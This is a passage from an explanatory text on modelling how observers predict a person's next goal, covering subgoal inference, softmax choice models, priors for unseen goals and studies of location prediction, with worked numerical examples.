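The network predicts the next few actions in order but treats the remaining activities and immediate intentions as unordered sets. It also removes any prediction that the hierarchy makes impossible. It beat the best sequence model without these constraints by 1.7 points for the next action and 7.3 points for the action two steps later. This is consistent with the larger task mattering more as the immediate context becomes less informative.

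The test is easier than real life in two ways. In its main comparison, *Neuro-Symbolic Hierarchical Intention Anticipation in Human Behavior* gives the network the correct labels for the actions seen so far, so the network doesn't have to recognise them. The episodes also combine data from recordings of separate actions, so their regularities may come partly from how the benchmark was built. The researchers also report that 96.8% of the predicted sequences obeyed all their logical rules, compared with 88.1% for the best alternative. But only 73.9% of the benchmark's own episodes obeyed them all, so obeying the rules is poor evidence of accuracy.

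### Inferring a subgoal from paths

Somebody has to write down the steps of an HTN in advance, but an observer can sometimes infer a subgoal from paths alone. The third experiment by Baker and colleagues tested whether people do this. Participants had to make predictions, unlike in the two experiments on changing goals.

Twenty-three people watched examples of an alien crossing a 17-by-8 grid to a marked goal. After each of four examples, with the earlier ones still on the screen, they compared two possible paths from a new starting point, one direct and one passing through a particular square, the suspected subgoal. They rated which path the alien would take on a nine-point scale. The eight conditions varied in whether the example paths were direct, whether there was a wall, and how far the suspected subgoal was from the final goal.

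When the alien had made a detour only to get around a wall, people expected it to take the direct path next time. When no obstacle explained the detour, they expected it to go through the same square again. They were more confident of this if the detour took the alien further out of its way, and with each additional example of it passing through that square from a different starting point.

Baker and colleagues compared three models of these judgments. A model with one final goal and at most one subgoal had a correlation of 0.96 with the judgments. An extension of the changing-goal model, which had done best in the earlier experiments, had a correlation of 0.54. The single-goal model had a correlation of −0.03, because it always predicts the direct path, regardless of the examples.

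The changing-goal model failed because it assumes that a bend in the alien's path means the alien changed its mind about where to go. It learns only that the alien changes its mind, so it predicts more changes without predicting when they will happen or which square the alien will head for. The even switching matrices have the same weakness. The subgoal model learns where the alien goes out of its way, which it can use from any starting point.

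An observer can use an agent's behaviour to choose between models. For each experiment, Baker and colleagues calculated how probable all the paths were under each model. In every experiment, the model that made the paths most probable also best matched people's judgments. Baker and colleagues suggest that observers infer both the kind of goal and the goal itself by finding what best explains the behaviour they have seen.

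However, the experiment provides little evidence about how an agent chooses a new goal. Participants chose between two paths the researchers had drawn, both ending at the same marked goal, and didn't have to predict what an alien would want after reaching it. The aliens also had no real next path, so nobody could check whether the participants' predictions were right.

### A subgoal for every bend

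An observer can explain any path perfectly by assuming enough subgoals. Even a wandering path looks efficient if there is a subgoal at every corner. Baker and colleagues address this problem with the Bayesian Occam's razor. Extra subgoals make the observed path more probable, but a more complicated goal has a lower prior probability because there are many such goals and the probability is divided among them.

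Suppose the friend thinks there is a 0.9 chance that the woman walks home from work without a regular stop, and a 0.1 chance that she has one, equally likely to be at any of 100 places. The prior for a regular stop at the post office is then 0.001. One evening she goes 200 metres out of her way to pass it. Using the detour score with β = 1 and distances in hundreds of metres, this is e², or about 7.4, times as likely if the post office is her regular stop than if she has none. The odds are still about 120 to 1 against the post office. If she makes the same detour on four evenings, the odds become 3.3 to 1 in favour. With a 500-metre detour, two evenings are enough to make them 24 to 1 in favour. If she strays in a different direction each evening, explaining each detour would require a different stop, and the friend should attribute them to carelessness.

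Whether an observer infers a subgoal depends on how heavily the prior penalises subgoals. If the penalty is too low, the observer will infer too many. But in Baker and colleagues' experiment, the subgoal model matched people's predictions well over nearly the whole range of priors, provided β was at least 2.

That model allowed one subgoal at most, but most real tasks have several steps, and an observer rarely knows how many. Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action with a Bayesian Nonparametric Subgoal Model*, model how people infer the hidden steps of a task. "Nonparametric" means that the number of subgoals isn't fixed in advance and can grow to fit the evidence. They point out that someone who has learned the steps of a coworker's task can recognise sooner what the coworker is doing, and help. Knowing the steps also lets an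 observer predict the next goal. For example, a potter's assistant who has worked out that the potter goes from the clay store to the wheel to the kiln can predict the wheel after seeing the potter leave the clay store.

### Choosing by value and cost

Task structure often leaves several goals open, and people tend to choose the one that is worth most to them for the least trouble. Liu and Spelke (2017) describe a long-standing proposal that people make sense of one another by assuming this tendency. They note that by the age of five, children assume that others plan their actions to get the greatest net benefit.

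The softmax function turns this into a transition model. Let V(*j*) be how much the agent values achieving goal *j*, and let *s*ᵢ be the state in which the current goal *i* leaves the agent. With C as the lowest cost of reaching a goal, as before,

**T(*j* | *i*) = exp(β[V(*j*) − C(*s*ᵢ, *j*)]) / Σₖ exp(β[V(*k*) − C(*s*ᵢ, *k*)])**

The sum is over the goals available to the agent. β measures how reliably the agent picks the better goal. This can differ from how efficiently it walks there, since some people choose their errands on a whim but then take the shortest route.

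Suppose that when the woman leaves the café she can go to a bakery, which is worth 3 to her, or a bank, which is worth 4. Subtracting a penalty for distance, 1 for the bakery and 3 for the bank, leaves 2 and 1. With β = 1, she goes to the bakery with probability e²/(e² + e¹) = 0.73 and to the bank with probability 0.27.

If she is at the library instead, the costs might be 3 for the bakery and 1 for the bank. The differences are then 0 and 3, so she goes to the bank with probability 0.95. If the friend is 60% sure that her current goal is the café and 40% sure that it is the library, the next-goal formula gives a probability of 0.46 for the bakery and 0.54 for the bank.

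Unlike a table of counts, this version of T depends on the map. If a closed bridge adds 2 to the cost of getting from the café to the bank, the bakery's probability rises from 0.73 to 0.95 the same day. An observer who relied on counts would have to wait for the change to appear in her habits.

The friend still needs to know how much she values each place. He could ask her, or work backwards from her choices. If she goes from the café to the bakery rather than the bank 73% of the time, the bakery must be ahead by 1 after subtracting the cost of reaching each place. Since the bank's cost is 2 higher, it must be worth 1 more to her. He can then use these values to predict where she will go from the library, even if he has never seen her there. He can test the model by checking such predictions from places where the costs are different, since some set of values will fit any frequencies from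 a single starting point.

When he has both a choice model and records of her past moves, he can combine them by replacing the group's average with the model's prediction in the formula for borrowing from other people. If that prediction, 0.73, counts as five observations, and he has seen her go to the bakery two of the eight times she left the café, his estimate is (2 + 5 × 0.73) / 13 = 0.43.

### Where the choice model goes wrong

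The formula's predictions depend on how the observer divides up the options. Suppose the bakery has two entrances and the friend lists them as separate goals, each worth 3 at a cost of 1. The bank's probability falls from 0.27 to 0.16, although nothing about her choice has changed. He can avoid this with a hierarchy, predicting first whether she wants bread or money and then which door she will use.

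It also looks only one goal ahead. Suppose she plans to visit both places and then go home. The bakery is 1 from the café and 1 from home, while the bank is 3 from the café, 3 from the bakery and 4 from home. If she goes to the bakery first, she walks 1 + 3 + 4 = 8. If she goes to the bank first, she walks 3 + 3 + 1 = 7. Applying the softmax to whole tours gives the bank a probability of 0.73 as her next goal, which exactly reverses the earlier prediction. The friend therefore needs to know whether she plans to run one errand or several.

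### Completed goals and returning needs

The model needs one more rule, because without it the model predicts that she will probably choose the bakery again after she arrives there. Once she is in the bakery, the cost of reaching it is 0, so its value minus cost is 3. If the cost of reaching the bank from there is 3, the bank's difference is only 1, and the formula gives the bakery a probability of 0.88 as her next goal.

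The remedy is to lower a goal's value when the agent completes it. If she needs to do an errand only once, the friend can take it off the list. The value of other errands recovers over time, at different rates. She will need another coffee in a few hours and another loaf in a couple of days, but she won't need another passport for years. Completing one goal can also change the value of another. After she buys ice cream, going home becomes much more valuable.

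An abandoned goal keeps its value, so if she turns back from the bank because of the queue, she is likely to try again.

Needs such as hunger become more pressing until the agent attends to them. Suppose lunch is worth 0 to her right after a meal and gains 1 for every hour that passes. The trip to the nearest place to eat subtracts 1 from that value, and her only other option is the bank, which is worth 1 after subtracting the trip there. Two hours after breakfast, she is equally likely to choose either. After five hours, she goes to eat with probability 0.95.

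Deadlines can change the order of goals without making any of them more valuable. If the bank shuts in twenty minutes and the bakery stays open until six, she would miss the bank by going to the bakery first, but she could still buy bread after going to the bank. The friend should ask what she would lose by postponing each errand. Once the bank has shut, going there is worth nothing for the rest of the day, so he should expect her to go to the bakery even if she is standing beside the bank.

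### Emergencies

Some goals come from events that neither the agent nor the observer could have planned for. Let ε be the probability that such an event decides the agent's next goal, and let E(*j*) be the probability that the event calls for goal *j*. Then

**P(next = *j* | current = *i*) = (1 − ε) × T(*j* | *i*) + ε × E(*j*)**

Suppose a nurse is taking medicine to a patient, which will take ten minutes, and does paperwork next 90% of the time unless an emergency interrupts. If emergencies arise at random, on average once every two hours, the chance of one in those ten minutes is about 0.08, so the probability of paperwork next is 0.92 × 0.9 = 0.83. The observer can avoid this drop in accuracy by listening for an alarm, but not by studying the nurse's routine more closely. Once an alarm sounds, the observer should ignore the routine and expect the nurse to go to the bedside of the patient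 having the emergency.

Ong, Quieta and Basura (2020) studied a setting of this kind in *Intention Inference in a Dynamic Multi-Goal Environment*. People controlled a nurse in a simulated environment. The model is meant for robots that work alongside hospital staff, in places where objectives and emergencies arise during the work. It keeps a probability for each possible intention and uses these to forecast the nurse's path, which a robot needs to plan its own movements. Ong and colleagues report excellent performance at inferring both the players' intentions and their paths. Predicting a path towards an emergency that has already begun is easier than predicting the next emergency, but it may be enough for a robot that only has to keep out of the way.

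After the emergency, the nurse's values again predict the next goal better than counts of past transitions. The first patient still needs the medicine, so the nurse will probably go back to deliver it, even if no alarm has ever interrupted that round before. These predictions assume that the nurse knows what the observer knows. If the observer has heard the alarm but the nurse hasn't, the nurse will carry on to the first patient and the observer will predict the wrong bed.

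## Goals the agent has never been seen to pursue

If no alarm has interrupted the nurse's round before, an observer who only counts past transitions gives the return to the first patient a probability of zero, even though it could still happen.

The woman's next goal can be new to her friend in three ways. An unseen transition takes her to a familiar place that she has never gone to straight from her current goal. For example, she goes to the gym every week, but has never gone there from the café. An unvisited place is one on the friend's list where he has never known her to go, such as the park across the road from the café. An unlisted goal is something he hasn't thought of at all, such as giving blood at a van that has come to the square for the day.

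The friend knows how often she goes to the gym in general. He knows where the park is and what people do there, but not whether she likes parks. He can't give the van any probability, because it isn't on his list.

"New" here means new to the observer's record. Krumm and Horvitz point out that when researchers first see a driver visit a place, it may already be an old favourite of the driver's.

### Why a zero never recovers

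Suppose the friend gives the park a prior of zero because the woman has never been there. She then walks seven blocks straight towards it. Inverse planning can score any place on the map, so he can work out that each block was twice as likely if she was going to the park as if she was going anywhere else. Together, the seven blocks favour the park by a factor of 128. But multiplying a prior of zero by 128 still gives zero, so he still doesn't expect her to go there.

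If he had given the park a prior of 0.01, its odds would have risen from 1:99 to 128:99, a probability of 0.56. With a prior of 0.001, he would have needed only three more blocks to reach about the same probability. The exact size of a small nonzero prior therefore hardly matters when inferring a current goal.

It matters much more for the next goal. While the woman is walking to the café, the next-goal formula assumes that her path is evidence about her next goal only through what it shows about her current one. So however long the friend watches, the park's probability can't exceed the largest value of T(park | *i*) over all current goals *i*. If he has set those values too low, nothing she does on the way to the café will correct them.

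The friend gets direct evidence only when she leaves the café and sets off for the park, which is then her current goal. T supplies the prior for this new walk, so a zero in T rules out the park in advance and also stops him from recognising it as her goal once she is on her way there.

### Leaving room for something new

The simplest way to avoid zeros is to add a small number α, called a pseudo-count, to every count:

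**T(*j* | *i*) = [*n*(*i* → *j*) + α] / [*n*(*i*) + α*K*]**

*K* is the number of possible next goals. Suppose the friend has seen the woman go from the café to the office six times and home four times, and that she could also go to the park, the library, the museum or the gym. With α = 1, the office gets a probability of 7/16, home gets 5/16, and each of the others gets 1/16. The Bayesian baseline of Doering and colleagues includes such pseudo-counts in its prior over destinations.

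The result depends heavily on the length of the list. If the friend lists 1,600 places instead of six, the same rule gives more than 99% of the probability to places she has never gone to from the café. He can avoid this by fixing the total number of pseudo-counts and dividing them among the places. For familiar goals, he can divide them according to how often she goes to each overall, so that the gym gets more than a shop she has visited once.

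Some transition probabilities should stay at zero. The post office had no chance of being the woman's next stop while she had nothing to wrap her present in, but a pseudo-count would give it a positive probability. The friend should reserve probability only for goals that the woman could take up next.

He still has to decide how much probability new goals should get in total. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, takes this from the record itself:

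**P(new next goal | *i*) ≈ *N*₁ / *n*(*i*)**

*N*₁ is the number of goals that have followed *i* exactly once. If we removed the departure to one of these goals from the record, its destination would be new to someone who had only the rest. Such departures make up a fraction *N*₁ / *n*(*i*) of all departures from *i*, so this fraction is a reasonable guess for the probability that the next departure leads to a new goal.

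Suppose the woman's neighbour has also left the café ten times: four for the office, three for home, and once each for the bank, the dentist and the cinema. The estimate for him is 3/10. For the woman it is zero, because she has gone to both of her destinations more than once. She may well be more regular than her neighbour, but ten departures can't show that she will never go anywhere else. The estimate is more reliable with longer records.

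The Chinese restaurant process always leaves some room for new goals. Its name comes from an imaginary restaurant where each arriving customer either joins an occupied table, with probability proportional to the number of people already there, or starts a new one. Here the customers are departures from the café and the tables are next goals:

**P(new next goal | *i*) = *c* / [*n*(*i*) + *c*]**

**P(old next goal *j* | *i*) = *n*(*i* → *j*) / [*n*(*i*) + *c*]**

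The concentration *c* controls how likely new goals are. If *c* = 1, then after ten departures the woman goes to the office with probability 6/11, home with probability 4/11, and somewhere new with probability 1/11. After 100 departures, the probability of somewhere new is 1/101. The pseudo-count formula gives the same results if the friend spreads a total of *c* pseudo-counts over an infinite list, so he no longer needs to know how long the list is.

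He can choose *c* by comparing the number of different goals he has seen with the number the process would produce. With *c* = 1, ten departures lead to about three different goals on average, while the woman has had two. The neighbour has had five, which fits *c* = 3 better. With that value, the neighbour's chance of going somewhere new is 3/13, or 0.23.

### How often people go somewhere new

In the Chinese restaurant process, new goals soon become rare. Real travellers seem to keep exploring for longer. Song, Koren and colleagues (2010), in *Modeling the scaling properties of human mobility*, proposed a model in which the chance of going somewhere new depends on *S*, the number of different places the person has already visited:

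**P(new) = ρ / *S*^γ**

Researchers modelled a person who has visited S places as going somewhere new ("exploration") with probability ρS^(−γ). Otherwise the person returns to an old place ("preferential return"), chosen with probability proportional to the number of past visits there. The researchers estimated γ and ρ from 1,000 users of a location service that recorded their positions every hour for two weeks. γ was 0.21, and ρ varied between people with an average of about 0.6. With these values, somebody who has visited 10 places has a 0.37 chance of going somewhere new, and somebody who has visited 100 has a 0.23 chance.

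The rule for returning to old places is the same as in the Chinese restaurant process, but the chance of visiting a new place declines far more slowly. A person with these average values would visit about 35 places in the first 100 moves and have a 0.28 chance of going somewhere new on the next move. In the restaurant process with *c* = 1, that chance would be about 0.01.

The higher figure probably overstates how often people take up new goals. A position recorded each hour may be a place the person was only passing through, and in a two-week record even a visit to a person's regular dentist counts as new the first time it appears.

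The model also helps little in predicting the next goal, because the chance of returning to a place doesn't depend on where the person is now. It gives a man the same chance of going to the gym next whether he is at the airport or at his desk. Song and colleagues designed the model for long-term patterns and acknowledge that it doesn't reproduce the short-term order of visits. The model picks a new place by drawing a distance and a random direction, so it can choose somewhere people wouldn't go, such as the middle of a lake.

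Later researchers found problems with preferential return. *The Effect of Recency to Human Mobility* (2015) points out that the rule tends to make the first place a person visits the most visited one, whereas real people strongly tend to return to places they visited recently. According to *Evidence for a Conserved Quantity in Human Mobility* (2016), the model correctly keeps the number of places in a person's routine stable but misses how those places change over time. The paper's alternative counts only visits from the last 200 days, so new places can replace old ones in the routine.

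### Which new place?

The park, the library, the museum and the gym have to share the 1/11 that the friend has set aside for new next goals. He can divide it by scoring each place on its features, such as how far it is from the café, what kind of place it is, and whether it is open:

**T(*j* | *i*) = P(new next goal | *i*) × exp(score(*i*, *j*)) / Σₖ exp(score(*i*, *k*)), for *j* new after *i***

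The sum covers all the places that have never followed *i*. One possible score is the choice model's value minus cost. Another is a weighted sum of features, whose weights the friend learns from transitions he has seen. If people in the town often go from a café to somewhere pleasant nearby, the park scores well even though the woman has never been there.

Suppose the scores assign 0.7 of the reserved probability to the park, 0.15 to the library, 0.1 to the museum and 0.05 to the gym. The gym gets the smallest share because few people exercise right after coffee and cake.

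| Next goal after the café | Counts alone | One pseudo-count each | Restaurant process with features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 0.600 | 0.438 | 0.545 |
| Home | 0.400 | 0.313 | 0.364 |
| Park | 0 | 0.063 | 0.064 |
| Library | 0 | 0.063 | 0.014 |
| Museum | 0 | 0.063 | 0.009 |
| Gym | 0 | 0.063 | 0.005 |

Both methods give the park about the same probability, but the pseudo-counts give all four new places equal probability. They also take more probability than the other method does from the office and home, which the friend has good evidence for.

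Unseen transitions are common even in large records that combine many people. Lyu, Lau and Xu (2026), in *Beyond Long-Tail POIs*, studied check-ins, which are locations people record with a phone app, from New York, Tokyo and California. Between 65% and 82% of the distinct transitions in the test data had occurred at most once in the training data from all users. In one New York example, a user went from a coffee shop to one of the most visited bus stations in the data, but nobody in the training data had gone directly from that coffee shop to that station. An earlier model, built to handle rarely visited places, wrongly predicted a bakery.

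Lyu and colleagues' own model, RECAP, learns common transitions with a small neural network, then raises the scores of places the user has visited before. A second network sets the size of each increase from six numbers, including the user's share of visits to the place, its distance, the time since the last visit, and how often the user has gone there from places of the same kind as the current one. The second network isn't given the place's identity, so it can apply what it learned from common transitions to ones nobody has made before.

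The table compares RECAP with K1-POI, which relies mainly on the user's latest check-in, and LLM4POI, a language model trained on check-in histories written as text. It gives the percentage of check-ins that each model predicted correctly with its first choice.

| Model | New York, all | New York, unseen transitions | Tokyo, all | Tokyo, unseen transitions | California, all | California, unseen transitions |
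|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1-POI | 22.9 | 7.9 | 24.6 | 5.5 | 16.0 | 4.4 |
| LLM4POI | 20.8 | 13.5 | 19.5 | 8.7 | 12.5 | 8.4 |
| RECAP | 28.4 | 13.4 | 27.5 | 8.1 | 19.6 | 9.5 |

All three models are much worse on transitions that nobody made in the training data. K1-POI gets worse by the most, as one would expect from a model that mostly memorises what follows what. The other two do better because they make more use of the user's own history. In New York, 72% of the transitions that had occurred at most once in training ended somewhere the user had already been. Check-ins leave out any stop the user didn't record, so some of these rare transitions may be two common ones with a missing stop between them.

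Places a person has never visited are harder to predict. For these, RECAP uses chains of other people's transitions. For example, the record may show people going from a café to a pizzeria and from the pizzeria to a cinema, but nobody going directly from the café to the cinema. This suggests that the cinema appeals to the café's customers, though the cinema may equally be their goal *after* next. Two-step chains connect 41% of the unseen transitions in New York, with an average of 209 candidates for each starting place. Three-step chains connect 77%, but with 1,738 candidates, about a third of all the places in the data.

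Lyu and colleagues measured how much these chains help, with the increases for familiar places switched off. Going from one step to two raised the share of unvisited destinations in the model's top 20 from 2.1% to 2.3% in New York and from 18.7% to 21.3% in California. Favouring familiar places makes unvisited ones even harder to find. Greatly reducing this preference in California raised the share of unvisited destinations in the top 20 from 6.6% to 19.6%, but the model's first choice was then right for 17.5% of all check-ins, down from 19.6%.

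In *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?*, Wang, Carroll and colleagues (2026) tested predictions of a person's next location from their present one, without data on the path between them. Using a week of phone data from Shenzhen, they gave a language model from OpenAI's GPT-5 series six days of past stops for each of 1,000 residents, along with the stops so far that Monday and the person's location at 2 p.m. The model then ranked 100 candidates for the next place where the person would stop for at least ten minutes. For 44.7% of the residents, the correct answer was a place they hadn't visited earlier in the week.

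| Method | First choice right, visited before | First choice right, not visited before |
|---|---|---|
| Rank places by the person's past visits | 55.3% | 0% |
| Language model | 33.1% | 0.4% |
| Model trained for this task | 51.7% | 13.9% |

Random guessing would be right 1% of the time, so the language model did worse than chance on unvisited places. This is partly because of how the researchers built the lists. The 99 wrong answers were the places nearest to the person, while the right answer could be anywhere. The right answer was the farthest of the 100 places in 62% of lists, so always picking the farthest place beats every model in the study. The language model tended to rank nearby places highly, which is sensible in real life but lowered its accuracy here. The trained model was right 42% of the time when the answer was the farthest place and 23% otherwise, so it may have learned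 that the answer is often the farthest place, as well as something about people.

The language model's accuracy on a subset of 300 people rose from 21.7% to 64.3% when the wrong answers were popular places instead. The probability an observer assigns to a new place always depends on the listed alternatives, and a real observer has to choose the list without knowing the answer.

Wang and colleagues also gave the trained model each person's age band, gender, occupation and income, but this didn't improve its predictions for unvisited places. Knowing what sort of person the woman is may therefore help her friend less than he would expect.

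### A prior over a whole map

Krumm and Horvitz built Predestination, a system that avoids having to choose a list of possible destinations by giving some probability to almost everywhere a driver could go. Its data came from 169 drivers, mostly in the Seattle area, who kept a GPS receiver in the car for about two weeks. They made 7,335 usable trips, and each could end in any of the 1,600 map cells.

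A closed-world model allows only destinations that the driver has already visited. Predestination uses an open-world prior, which mixes this with two other sources of probability:

**P_open(*i*) = (1 − α − β) × P_closed(*i*) + α × W(*i*) + β × G(*i*)**

Here α and β are mixing weights, unrelated to the pseudo-count and the rationality parameter. P_closed(*i*) is the share of the driver's past trips that ended in cell *i*. W(*i*) covers the area around past destinations, because people often choose a petrol station or a supermarket near somewhere they already go. Krumm and Horvitz drew ten kilometre-wide rings around each past destination and measured how often new destinations later appeared in each ring. They gave the inner rings more probability than the outer ones.

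G(*i*) covers new destinations outside all the rings. It is based on how often trips ended on each type of ground cover, using a government map that assigns every 30-metre square to one of 21 types. Spreading the probability evenly would have made drivers as likely to end up in a lake as at a shopping centre. Trips ended most often on commercial land and low-density housing. A few ended on water, since a square classed as water can include some shoreline.

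Suppose a driver's α is 0.3 and her β is 0.1. A cell she has never visited, with 2% of the ring probability and 0.1% of the ground-cover probability, gets a probability of 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0061. In the study, α and β fell over time as the record covered more of each driver's usual places. The chance of a new goal also falls with experience under the Chinese restaurant process, but Krumm and Horvitz measured how fast it fell instead of assuming a formula.

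To predict where a trip would end, they combined this prior with two kinds of evidence from the trip so far. The first was how efficiently the driver was approaching each cell, measured as the reduction in estimated driving time to that cell divided by the time already spent driving. The second was how long the whole trip would take if it ended there, since few car trips last for hours. They tested three versions on 3,667 trips.

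| Version | Record of past destinations | Evidence from the trip | Median error halfway through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple closed-world | Days before the test | No | About 5 km |
| Open-world | Days before the test | Yes | About 3 km |
| Complete data, closed-world prior | Whole survey, except the test trip | Yes | About 2 km |

The open-world version was two kilometres more accurate than the simple closed-world one, but this doesn't show that the better prior was responsible. The simple version also didn't use the trip as evidence, and observing half a trip should improve predictions with any prior. A fair test would have given the closed-world prior the same evidence.

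Krumm and Horvitz compared the two priors on their own by measuring how far each was from the distribution of destinations over the driver's whole survey. After one day, the closed-world prior was about 1.7 times as far from that distribution as the open-world prior, and the open-world prior's advantage shrank over the following days. The measure is infinite if a prior gives zero probability to a place where the driver does go, so they first spread 1% of the closed-world probability evenly over the map. The factor of 1.7 depends partly on that choice of 1%.

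The results also combine trips to old and new destinations, so they don't show how accurate the system was for new ones. The system predicted where the current trip would end. To predict the goal after that, an observer could still use the open-world prior, perhaps with rings around the driver's current destination, but wouldn't yet have any driving towards the next goal to combine with the prior.

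### Goals missing from the list

A grid laid over a map can include every place a driver might go. Most kinds of goals can't be listed so completely, so an observer may need a way to notice that his list is incomplete. He can add an entry for "something else" and assume that a person with an unlisted goal is equally likely to turn left or right at each corner. Suppose "something else" has a prior probability of 0.01, and the person makes five turns in a row that would each have a probability of only 0.12 if she were going to any of the listed places. The probability of "something else" then rises to about 0.93.

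The friend now knows that she probably isn't going to the café, the library or the gym, but he doesn't know where she is going. To predict her next goal, he needs a row of T for "something else", and his best option is to use her overall tendency to go home or to the office. This is better than using the row for whichever wrong place her path resembles.

Sometimes the observer learns about new goals while the system is running. *Online Dynamic Goal Recognition in Gym Environments* (Shamir, Elhadad and colleagues, 2025) defines a version of the problem in which the observer first learns how the environment works, then receives a set of possible goals, then observes the agent. New sets of goals can arrive later. The paper provides software for six recognisers based on reinforcement learning, all of which must be given the set of possible goals. Only four of them can practically adapt to a new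 set.

Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, model an observer who comes up with possible goals for an agent. The agent stacks lettered blocks to spell a word from top to bottom, and the observer has to guess the word. Nine to eleven blocks can spell about 150 to 800 English words, so planning for every one is slow. Instead, the observer thinks of words that would complete what the agent has already built. An *i* on top of *nk* suggests "pink". If the agent then puts a *t* on top of the *p* block, "pink" is still a natural completion of *ink*, but an agent who wanted to spell it wouldn't have covered the *p*. Inverse planning therefore lowers the probability of "pink".

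The method extends Sequential Inverse Plan Search, which keeps a small collection of weighted guesses and drops weak ones. After each action, it proposes some new guesses and gives each the weight

**weight(*g*) = P(*g*, actions so far) / Q(*g*)**

The numerator is the prior probability of goal *g* times the likelihood of the actions given *g*, as in Bayes' rule. Dividing by Q(*g*), the probability of proposing *g*, prevents a word from seeming likely just because the method proposes it often. Suppose the numerator is 0.02 for "pink" and 0.01 for "sink", and the method proposes "pink" 50% of the time and "sink" 5% of the time. Each "pink" proposal then has a weight of 0.04, and each "sink" proposal has a weight of 0.2. Out of 100 proposals, about 50 will be "pink", with a total weight of 2, and about 5 will be "sink", with a total weight of 1, which matches the two-to-one ratio of the numerators.

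The researchers tested the model on 100 people, who typed in their guesses as they watched and could remove any they no longer believed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the model's guesses and people's was between 0.33 and 0.36, depending on how many guesses the model kept. The version that kept only two guesses at a time came closest to people. The overlap was 0.31 for a model that considered every possible word, and between 0.30 and 0.32 for one that proposed words without checking them against the actions. When the participants were randomly split in half, the two halves' guesses overlapped by 0.44.

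These differences are small, and the researchers had tuned the models' settings to match the same people's answers. They also excluded about a fifth of the responses, most of them from people who added guesses but never removed any. Those people hadn't followed the instructions, but excluding them makes the remaining participants look more like a model that discards bad guesses. Better evidence comes from sequences like the one with "pink", where people were considerably more accurate than the model that didn't check its proposals.

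Proposing goals doesn't remove the problem of zeros, because Q is zero for any word the observer never thinks of, and that word never enters the collection. The observer in this experiment also knew that the goal was an English word. Without some knowledge of what goals look like, an observer would have nothing to propose.

Language models can draw on broad knowledge to suggest goals the agent has never been seen to pursue. In *AutoToM* (2025), a language model proposes a small set of hypotheses about an agent's mental state, and the system removes the unlikely ones and weighs the rest using Bayesian inference. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) uses a language model to propose an agent's possible preferences and to update their probabilities after each action. The models in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*,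 by contrast, had to choose from a list, so they could not give a goal that wasn't on it.

*AutoToM* also uses the language model to estimate the probabilities in the Bayesian calculation. This makes the method easy to apply to new situations, but it makes the check on a proposal less independent. If the model overestimates how often people go from cafés to museums, it may both propose the museum and overrate the evidence for it. With a map and a planner, the friend can at least calculate the likelihood of her path separately.

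A language model can also propose *next* goals. If the friend asks one what a woman carrying a picnic blanket might do after buying coffee, it will probably suggest the park. But he can't yet check this suggestion against her actions on the way there, so the quality of the prediction depends entirely on how well the language model has learned what people tend to do.

### Why records can't rank unseen goals by themselves

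Suppose two new places, A and B, have opened. The woman has never been to either, and the friend knows nothing else about them. If he swapped their names, every entry in his records would stay the same, so the records give him no reason to think she is more likely to go to one than the other. He can use Good-Turing or the Chinese restaurant process to estimate how much probability to reserve for new places, but he can only divide it equally between A and B.

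To do better, he needs to know something about A and B and to assume that the woman will treat new places like similar old ones. Every method that ranks unvisited places makes this kind of assumption. Predestination assumes that new destinations tend to be close to old ones, or on similar land. *Exploration Space Theory* (2026), a proposal for recommending places to visit, groups a new place with the most similar existing ones until the system has data about it. A method that uses other people's visits to A and B assumes that the woman is like those people. A language model's suggestions rely on similarities between her situation and situations in its training data.

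The friend also has to choose what counts as similar. Suppose that after the café the woman often goes to the library and hardly ever to the gym. A bookshop has opened beside the gym, and a swimming pool beside the library. He should expect her to try the bookshop if the kind of place matters most to her, and the pool if location does. He can't find out which matters more by recording more of her visits to the library and the gym, because those visits fit both explanations equally well.

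He could learn more from other places she already knows. If she also avoids a second gym near the library but goes to a second library near the first gym, the kind of place probably matters more than its location. He should then favour the bookshop, assuming she chooses new places for the same reasons as old ones.

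## When the present path also reveals the next goal

The next-goal formula assumes conditional independence, meaning that once the friend knows the woman's current goal, her path gives him no more information about her next one. This assumption can fail if she chooses her route to the café to suit wherever she is going afterwards, or if something lasting about her, such as a dislike of crowds, affects both her route and her next goal.

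### Choosing a route with the next goal in mind

Suppose the friend is certain that the woman is cycling to a café in the railway station. After the café she goes to the office with probability 0.6 and home with probability 0.4. The station has a bicycle rack on each side of the tracks, and both are equally far from her. The office is to the east and her home is to the west. Since she has to come back for her bicycle, she uses the east rack with probability 0.8 if she is going to the office next and 0.3 if she is going home.

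The friend sees her take the road to the east rack. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 for the office and 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 for home. After rescaling, the office has a probability of 0.8. The next-goal formula would have left it at 0.6, because both roads are equally good ways to reach the café.

In general,

**P(next = *j* | current = *i*, path) ∝ T(*j* | *i*) × P(path | current = *i*, next = *j*)**

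The goal transition model T is now a prior, which the path can update. Under conditional independence, the last factor is the same for every *j*.

Inverse planning can supply this factor if the friend scores the whole trip, including the journey after the café. If the east rack makes the trip to the office 139 metres shorter and the trip home 85 metres longer, the softmax with β = 1 and distances in hundreds of metres gives a probability of choosing that rack of 0.8 when the office is next and 0.3 when home is next.

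### Inferring both goals together

Usually the friend is unsure of the current goal too. He can then treat each *pair* of goals as one hypothesis. Before he sees the walk, the probability of a pair is P(*i*) × T(*j* | *i*), so by Bayes' rule

**P(current = *i*, next = *j* | path) ∝ P(*i*) × T(*j* | *i*) × P(path | *i*, *j*)**

Adding up the pairs that share a next goal gives the prediction.

In the original town example, the walk had a likelihood of 0.09 if the woman was going to the café. Suppose this was an average of two likelihoods, 0.12 if she was going to the office afterwards and 0.045 if she was going home. Suppose also that her next goal made no difference to her route if she was going to the library or the gym first.

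| Current goal, next goal | Prior | Likelihood of the walk | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Café, office | 0.300 | 0.120 | 0.360 |
| Café, home | 0.200 | 0.045 | 0.090 |
| Library, office | 0.025 | 0.140 | 0.035 |
| Library, home | 0.225 | 0.140 | 0.315 |
| Gym, home | 0.250 | 0.080 | 0.200 |

The café, library and gym still have probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. But the probability that the office comes next rises from 0.305 to 0.395, and the probability that home comes next is now 0.605.

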